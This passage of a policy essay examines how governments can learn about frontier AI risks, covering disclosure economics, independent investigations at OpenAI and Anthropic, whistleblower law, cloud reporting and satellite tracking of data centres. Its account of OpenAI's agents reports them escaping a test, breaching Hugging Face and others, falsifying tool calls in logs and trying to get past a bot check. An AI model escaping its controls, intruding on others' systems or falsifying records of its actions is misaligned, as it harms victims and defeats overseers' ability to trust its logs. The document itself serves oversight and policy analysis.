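| The developer judges it reportable | 0.5 | 0.50 | Wider and clearer definitions, safe harbours |
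| The developer reports it fully | 0.9 | 0.28 | Penalties for false statements, audits |
| The authority understands the report | 0.8 | 0.32 | Skilled staff, standard forms |

With these figures, making every report complete would raise the share of events a government hears of by only about three percentage points, while a definition that companies always applied as intended would double that share. To hear of nine in ten events, a government would need each step to succeed about 97% of the time.

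A reform that helps at one step can do harm at another. Suppose a wider definition raises the second figure from 0.5 to 0.9 but brings in so many reports that officials understand only 40% of them. The overall chance then falls slightly, to 0.23. Heavy fines could have a similar effect if they made reports more accurate but gave companies a reason to monitor less.

The worst delays in the 2026 breakouts came at the first two steps, but detection can fail for much longer than it did in those cases. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months, according to a security blogger's reading of its risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected Anthropic's rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reporting deadline that starts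 at discovery would not have produced a report any earlier.

### What silence can tell a government

Economists have studied when a company will volunteer bad news. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* gave grounds for optimism by arguing that outsiders can infer bad news from a company's silence if they know it has some information and can check whatever it discloses.

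Suppose five developers have tested their safeguards and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each wants officials to think its safeguards are good. A developer can withhold its score but can't lie about it, and officials assume that a silent developer has the average score of the silent ones. If all five stay silent, that average is 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The average of the rest is then 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, so officials can infer its score.

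In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye showed that this reasoning fails when outsiders can't tell whether a silent company knows anything. Suppose there are ten developers, two with safeguards at each level, but only one of each pair has run the test. The five untested companies have no score to publish and no way of proving that they don't have one. If the tested companies with 20 and 40 keep quiet, officials will expect a silent company to score:

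(5 × 60 + 20 + 40) ÷ 7 ≈ 51

Both companies do better by withholding their results and passing for untested companies, while the company with 60 still publishes. The government therefore misses the two worst results, which are the ones it most needs.

A low score is harder to hide when officials know that more companies have run the test. If nine in ten companies at every level had run it, officials would expect a silent company to score about 34, and only the companies that scored 20 would keep quiet. A duty to test can therefore make voluntary disclosure more informative, even if the law doesn't require companies to publish anything. But California's SB 53 sets no minimum for how often a company must assess the risks from internal use, so if a company sends nothing new for a quarter, Cal OES can't easily tell whether it had nothing to summarise or held something back.

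Developers' reports are even harder to rely on for incidents, because a developer that reports none may have had none, missed one or decided that one didn't count. Even a candid report leaves some doubt about what it omits. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming facts it could have kept to itself, but added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

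Silence can also have an innocent explanation. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that companies will withhold some information if disclosing it would hurt their business, for example by helping competitors. Outsiders then can't assume the worst about a silent company, even when they know it has the information. AI developers often say they keep information secret because competitors would use it, and sometimes this is true.

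### Six days at OpenAI

A government has more reason to trust a developer's account if someone else has checked it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

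The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data came from 7 July or later. This left out the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

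The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigation's scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

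Those last exclusions are the most serious for a government, because the outsiders investigated the agents' conduct but not the company's. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier and let the evaluation continue, so the company's monitoring and judgement delayed everyone's knowledge of the breach. OpenAI covered its own conduct in a separate report. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter account under the same title, notes that the investigators did not see that report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their scope.

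METR had recently published its own view of what such an investigation needs, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. OpenAI met some of these needs:

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
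| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |

The investigators checked whether the data OpenAI gave them was representative. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have left out agents that behaved differently. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A government could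 use the same method to check whether a developer had handed over a representative set of records, if it had a second set to compare them with.

They were less confident about their analysis. The transcripts were so long that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

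OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. According to the redaction statement at the top of the report, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where noted. One of the noted redactions covers details of how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing credits for the analysis.

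Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". The press was less enthusiastic. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed the short period that OpenAI let the outsiders examine and pointed out that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact prompt it gave the agents. Both views are reasonable. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and that a narrow one can establish basic facts sooner. But a narrow investigation by respected outsiders can make a company's whole account look verified when they checked only part of it.

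### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

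METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

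METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of it. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its rivals move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It could also share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

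Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its spring pilot study of four companies, noted the important redactions in the text and stated that there were no others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers had worked from the risk report alone, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access gives the evaluator more information but probably leads to more redactions, so the public has to rely more on the evaluator's word.

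METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

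The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the doubt that would have given an official reason to ask questions.

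Anthropic's account then changed within days. Early in November it wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had probably met it already, though Cotra had not seen the unredacted report. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, basing this on expected rather than observed progress. The company might have said so without METR's findings, but they gave outsiders a figure to compare with Anthropic's wording.

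METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning on automated research. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the survey of how staff used the model had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. An official who had only Anthropic's report might not have known how weak the survey evidence was.

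On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report so that the committee could see the withheld evidence. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the material was highly commercially sensitive but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

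Byrne has the better argument about sharing the evidence with officials. Anthropic says it worries that rivals would learn how to move faster, which is a reason not to publish the evidence but a much weaker reason to keep it from officials who can protect it. The evidence could still leak, and giving it to a committee of politicians is riskier than giving it to a government office with secure systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report published but wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version, which would not require Anthropic's agreement.

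### How often other industries report

Companies in other industries often fail to report problems even when the law is clear. Voluntary reporting can also leave regulators uninformed. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals, which were not then required to report problems with medical devices, had told the Food and Drug Administration about fewer than 1% of them. It also found that the more serious a problem was, the less likely anyone was to report it. Congress made reporting by hospitals compulsory in 1990.

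Compulsory reporting has gaps too. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) compared the official US survey of employers with other records in Michigan, such as compensation claims, and estimated that the survey missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Since 2015, US employers have had to report any work-related amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration received 10,388 reports in the first year, but estimated that employers might have failed to report half or more of all severe injuries.

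An employer can hardly overlook an amputation or doubt that it must be reported. So the invented 0.9 chance that a company fully reports an event it knows is reportable may be too high. If the chance were 0.5, the government would hear of only 14% of events. But the safety agency believed that many small and medium-sized employers didn't know about the rule. Frontier developers have legal departments and can't plausibly claim ignorance, although those departments are also better at finding narrow readings of a definition.

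The AI industry's reporting rate is also harder to measure because, when an agent misbehaves inside a company, the only evidence may be in that company's logs. Injured workers see doctors and file claims, so researchers can compare employers' reports with independent records. But an AI company's logs can record far more than a factory does, and the company can search them afterwards, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its past tests. A government could therefore learn about old events if developers kept good records and had a reason to search them.

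Aviation has had more success by giving people something in return for a report. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's policy, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the regulator can still record the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not involve a crime or an accident, and must be the pilot's first in five years. Other pilots can learn the most from such honest mistakes that did little harm.

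Immunity encourages pilots to report their mistakes partly because air traffic controllers or the rest of the crew may have seen them. A developer may be the only one who knows that its agent slipped out of a test and back again, and if it expects no punishment, immunity gives it little reason to report. A pilot also decides alone, while an engineer who wants to report must usually persuade managers and lawyers. And NASA, which collects the pilots' reports, can hide a pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of others, but readers could probably guess which of five or six companies had filed a report about a frontier model.

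### Fines, records and immunity

Penalties for false statements improve the third step, as long as someone can discover the falsehood. If a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught, California's maximum penalty of $1 million amounts to an expected cost of $100,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover, or an expected €30 million at the same odds. Raising the chance of discovery would deter both companies more, without a larger fine.

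Penalties also encourage companies to write less. Their lawyers will prefer vague sentences, which are hard to prove false, to precise ones. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably comply with a rule against false statements because the central estimate was below two. A government could reduce this problem with a reporting form that has separate fields for the estimate, the range and the evidence for each, so that any omission would be obvious.

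A duty to preserve records makes detection and later checking easier. At OpenAI, most of the transcripts were missing some activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset. They also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not feasibly reconstruct these times within the limits on time and computing, so the investigators had to estimate them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, so a preservation rule should also require a log that the agents can't alter.

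Keeping full records takes storage and creates a security risk. One part of OpenAI's system held about 20 million files and directories from the incident, and many single transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Such records can contain working attack methods, customers' data and trade secrets, which makes them valuable to thieves. A law could limit the burden by requiring companies to keep all records for a few months and those of incidents and near misses for years. The shorter period would have to allow for incidents that are discovered late, and three months would not have covered Anthropic's eleven-month gap.

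Safe harbours mainly help by making companies more willing to report. The aviation policy suggests sensible limits: a short deadline for reporting, no protection for deliberate violations, and none once someone has suffered serious harm. The drawback is that some careless companies escape a penalty they deserve. Lawmakers could lessen this problem by protecting companies from fines but not from victims' claims, though a company that feared a lawsuit more than a fine would then gain little from reporting. A safe harbour also needs a credible threat of punishment for companies that stay silent, so it will work better where officials have other ways of finding out what happened.

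### Auditors and the staff to read reports

Independent audits can help with the first three steps. An auditor may find events that the company missed, question its reading of the law and compare its reports with its records. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, but those auditors have no duty to share their findings with the government.

Thorough audits require specialists, who are scarce. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to answer one main question. Doing the same at six companies every quarter would take about 660 person-weeks a year, or roughly 14 full-time specialists. Computing can cost more than salaries. The three investigators at OpenAI spent at most 18 person-days on site, so their computing credits came to more than $22,000 per person-day.

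An auditor who depends on a company for money may be reluctant to criticise it. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR goes further and takes no payment, but it did use free computing from both companies and needed their permission for access. Government funding or a levy on developers would remove the financial dependence, but only a legal right of access would remove the need for permission.

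Cotra (2026) makes the more basic objection, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to test it, and the science of how AI might escape human control has neither. A model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to game that test. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that many researchers can debate it.

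The objection is strong against an audit that certifies a model as safe, but weaker against checks of simpler facts, such as whether a company carried out a promised assessment, kept its logs or reported an incident its staff had discussed. METR noticed that Anthropic's public report sounded more certain than its private one, and didn't need a settled science of AI risk to do so. A law could require annual checks of such facts now and leave judgements about safety to fuller investigations. It could also require auditors to send officials their unredacted findings, which would give the government more information than the public gets without exposing secrets to rivals.

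Officials still have to understand what they receive. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages and covered six months. If five companies each wrote at that rate, they would produce 1,860 pages a year, which one person could read. Judging the reports is harder, because an official would have to notice, as METR did, that a staff survey was too weak to support the conclusion. Using AI to read the reports would save time but bring back the problem the investigators had with GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly if the model came from the company under review.

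According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead author, how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its system for years. The study also concludes that the state needs stronger evaluation and assessment and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Both will be difficult while SB 53's incident-reporting rules give Cal OES no power to inspect a company's records.

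It will be hard to hire people for this work because the companies want them too. One of the study's writers has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. A state could offer higher salaries or borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. It would also need rules on how soon an official who has read every developer's confidential reports could go to work for one of those developers.

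## What can a government learn without the developers?

Developers can limit what auditors see unless the law guarantees access. But without waiting for a developer's report, a government can learn from the developer's employees and investors, the enormous data centres it rents or builds, and the traces its AI agents sometimes leave on other people's computers.

### Employees

An employee can report things that leave no trace outside the company, such as a skipped test or a warning that managers dismissed. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which OpenAI staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Two employees warned top executives months before the Hugging Face breach, according to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*. If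 they had also told a government, it could have asked about the monitoring before the breach, even though it would not have known that a break-in was coming.

California's SB 53 protects two groups of employees, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, such as an incident the company failed to report or a misleading statement about risk. "Covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If the employer then punishes them, it must show that the report was not the reason.

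Suppose a safety engineer at OpenAI had wanted to report the agents' escape in late May. California later decided that even the breach in July was not reportable, so the company probably broke no reporting rule by keeping quiet about the escape. The law would have protected the engineer only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken such a rule, or that the escape pointed to a danger large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. An engineer who wasn't sure of either would have taken a legal risk by calling the attorney general.

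SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Late amendments to the bill removed them, according to the California Assembly analysis. The law also doesn't clearly protect an employee who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

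SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter. But LawAI warns that a company could often identify who made a report, especially if few people are eligible to use the channel, and that the law does not expressly forbid companies from trying.

Confidentiality agreements can silence people whom the law would otherwise protect. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bars agreements that would stop covered employees from making protected reports, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New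 AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and warnings about AI safety usually don't qualify. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. This test would have suited the engineer in the example much better than California's. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that offered nearly the same protections and extended them to contractors. Congress had passed neither version when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

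In October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about safety researchers the company had fired, and asked him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Outsiders can rarely tell whether a dismissal was retaliation, and that uncertainty alone may discourage others from speaking out.

The EU's AI Office launched a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. It is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of the companies the Office supervises (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). They can write anonymously in any EU language, and officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the sender's identity (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). This is useful because a first message will often leave out something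 officials need. Legal protection against retaliation followed on 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025), but it probably does little for an engineer whose employer is in San Francisco.

One employee sees only part of a company. A member of a security team may know that an agent escaped but not why the company trained it as it did, and may think colleagues are ignoring a problem they have already fixed. Officials also have to judge what employees tell them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that California's attorney general was hiring an AI expert for this purpose.

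Employees may also see less of the research, and so have less to report, as AI takes over more of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its models speed up its work.

### Cloud companies and their customers

Many developers rent computing from cloud companies, which know who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. To help find foreign developers, Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 US order directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report the identity of any foreign customer that paid to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

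Until Commerce set its own test, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's minimum size, according to the text in the Federal Register. A foreign customer could have avoided a report by training more slowly on a smaller cluster. The order would also have required foreign companies that resell American computing to check their customers' identities and report training runs to the American supplier, which would pass the reports to Commerce.

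These duties rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Commerce therefore never received regular reports of this kind.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a broader scheme in 2023, shortly before the order. Under it, the US government would require computing providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, above a threshold that officials would keep adjusting. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers. Such a scheme could cover American developers, whom the order's cloud provisions left out. It could also give the government early notice, because customers have to arrange for chips before training starts.

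A cloud company is a useful source of information because it is separate from the developer. When a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, the supplier and the customer are the same company, and the government must again rely on what the developer tells it. A law covering only cloud companies might also encourage developers to build their own sites. Even an outside supplier may be reluctant to upset a very large customer. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed $895.4 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

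### Data centres from above

A developer can keep a model secret much more easily than the data centre that houses it. Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres with satellite images, planning documents and company statements. Its database is the nearest public substitute for the list of clusters that the US government stopped requiring in 2025.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts recognise a site by looking for cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse may have one of these features but seldom has all three. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched images of the area for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana.

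Planning documents add details that images can't show. Backup generators burn diesel, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which may list the number and capacity of the generators. Some permit applications include blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators also announce large new connections. These sources can reveal a site two or three years before its last buildings open, although plans change and some local governments publish little.

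To estimate a site's size, the analysts count its cooling units and measure the fans. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits how much computing it can hold. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one type of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

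Epoch AI thinks an estimate of the power available to a site's computers is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. That is good enough to tell a leading developer's site from a university's, but too rough to show whether a cluster is just above or below a legal limit.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Epoch AI compared its database with estimates of chip sales and calculated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The sales estimates don't show where the missing capacity is. Many sites below 100 megawatts escape notice, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

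This method also works abroad, where American reporting requirements would not apply. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger in China. But foreign sites can be harder to assess, because permits may not be public and Chinese substations often sit inside a plain rectangular building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images. A government starting its own programme would need to train or hire analysts. It could improve on the public estimates by using its own satellites and requiring utilities to provide their records.

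### What a building's power says about training

Epoch AI found six sources for the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. That figure can be used to calculate how much training each building could do.

Some of the electricity runs the cooling and other equipment. Using Epoch AI's default ratio for operators other than the largest cloud companies, the computers get:

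147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW

Suppose each chip needs 1.2 kilowatts, roughly the figure for Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI multiplies by about 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and the network, so the number of chips is:

105,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 50,000

If each chip can perform 5 × 10^15 operations per second at the low numerical precision common in frontier training, and the developer achieves 40% of that speed, the building performs:

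50,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 operations per second

At this rate, a training run would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the time could be as short as 8 days or as long as 16. A run of 10^27 operations, about the scale of today's leading models, would take nearly four months.

An official can conclude from the power estimate that whoever uses this building could train a reportable model in two weeks. But the same power would support ten runs of 10^26 operations, a popular chatbot, or thousands of agents doing the company's own research. A single run could also be spread across several sites. The estimate would be the same for a developer whose methods were twice as efficient.

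The start of a training run is hard to see from outside. Satellite images show how much power a site could use, while a utility's meter shows how much it is using. If consumption rose from 30 to 100 megawatts in a day, the developer might have started training, or it might have launched a product. A cloud company could make a better guess because it knows which customer is using the chips. Analysts with only satellite images often can't tell who the customer is, because developers and cloud companies keep many of their agreements secret.

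Intelligence agencies could learn some of this by intercepting communications or recruiting insiders. Governments publish very little about such work, so outsiders can't judge how much it adds. These methods are also better suited to foreign developers, because American agencies face strict legal limits on spying on American companies, which include most of the leading developers.

### Victims and outside researchers

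When an agent enters someone's systems, they can learn about its behaviour without the developer's help. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI had linked its own agents to the incident. A government that read the announcement would have known what had happened but not which company to question.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, records later accounts that added more victims and details. On 28 July Reuters reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a technology company in New York. On 25 September researchers at Parse, a start-up, published a reconstruction of the attack. They found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links and had tried to use another AI model to get past a test meant to block bots. OpenAI said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

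Such traces are valuable because the developer does not control them. OpenAI could choose which transcripts to give the investigators it invited, but it could not redact what its agents had left on other companies' services. Officials could compare the two and ask about any activity that appeared only in the outside traces.

However, reconstruction is slow. Parse published more than ten weeks after the intrusion ended. The researchers could recover what the agents did but not why training had produced that behaviour. Victims also have to notice an intrusion and recognise that an AI carried it out, which will be harder for a small business than for a company that hosts AI models.

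Public incident databases can help officials find patterns, but they mostly collect what journalists, companies and researchers have already published. The number of entries depends partly on press interest, so a year with twice as many entries isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. If an agent escapes its controls but stays inside its developer's network and harms nobody outside the company, the incident will not appear unless someone at the company discloses it.

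Governments can also invite reports from outsiders, as California and the AI Office do. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires companies that build products on another provider's model to identify themselves when they complain. A small firm that depends on the model may therefore hesitate to complain about its supplier.

### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business and the risks it faces. Investors can sue if it misleads them, so its lawyers have a reason to include facts that its publicists would leave out. This information still comes from the developer, but a different law requires it, and officials can compare it with what the company tells safety regulators.

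Comparing versions of a company's documents can be informative, as Zinner shows with one passage from Anthropic's share offering. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

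Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so an official who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the news. In its 9 November safety report on its latest model, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This can be true alongside the statement in the filing, which covered the company's overall progress and the models it expected to build.

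In the filing, Anthropic did not identify those future models or state how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR's public assessment lacked these details too, because Anthropic had redacted the forecasts of future models' performance. Investors and governments therefore learned the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its front page that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The commission's rules exist to protect investors, so they may require a company to disclose a danger to its profits in more detail than a danger to the public.

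Filings reveal more about plans and money. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the October version, that automating AI research was Anthropic's core business plan. The computing commitments suggest how fast the company expects to grow, though a dollar figure does not show how much computing will go to training. This information became public because Anthropic decided to sell shares to the public. A developer that raises money only from private investors need not publish anything similar.

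### Which facts still depend on the developer

The outside sources are strongest on physical facts and weakest on what happens inside the company:

| Fact | Best source outside the company's own reports | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster exists | Satellite images and permits | During construction, sometimes years before completion | Misses small or unusual sites |
| Its size | Cooling equipment, permits and chip sales | As the equipment arrives | Error of up to 1.4 times in most cases |
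| Who uses it | The cloud company | At the start of the contract, if a law required it | No separate witness if the developer owns the site |
| A training run has started | The cloud company or the utility | Within days, if a law required it | Other work can look similar |
| A model behaves dangerously | Victims, researchers and employees | Days to months afterwards | Misses most events inside the company |
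| How a company uses a model internally | Employees | Whenever someone decides to speak | One person's partial view |
| AI is speeding up research | Employees | Often months late | Measuring it requires the company's data |

Even without the owners' cooperation, a government could therefore rebuild much of the cluster list that the US government lost in 2025. It could use the list to choose whom to question and to cross-check what developers report.

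Outside information can't replace the developer's own records of a model's behaviour, internal use or effect on research. Two companies with identical data centres might use them very differently, one to serve customers and the other to run agents that design its next model. An employee might tell officials about the second company's work, but officials would need its logs and test results to find out how far the work had gone.

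### The costs of looking

Identifying cloud customers intrudes the most on privacy. Under the 2023 order, records on foreign customers would have included names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and the internet addresses and times of each login. The order's identity checks applied to any foreign person who opened an account with a reseller, however small the account. A high computing threshold would exempt ordinary customers. Thieves or foreign spies could misuse the records, and a government would not need most of them just to find frontier training runs.

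Tracking buildings reveals less that is private, because rivals can also buy satellite images and the research firm SemiAnalysis already sells companies its analysis of data centres. A detailed public map of generators and substations might help a saboteur, so a government could publish totals and withhold the layouts. Utility records are more sensitive because they could show competitors when a developer was using its chips most heavily.

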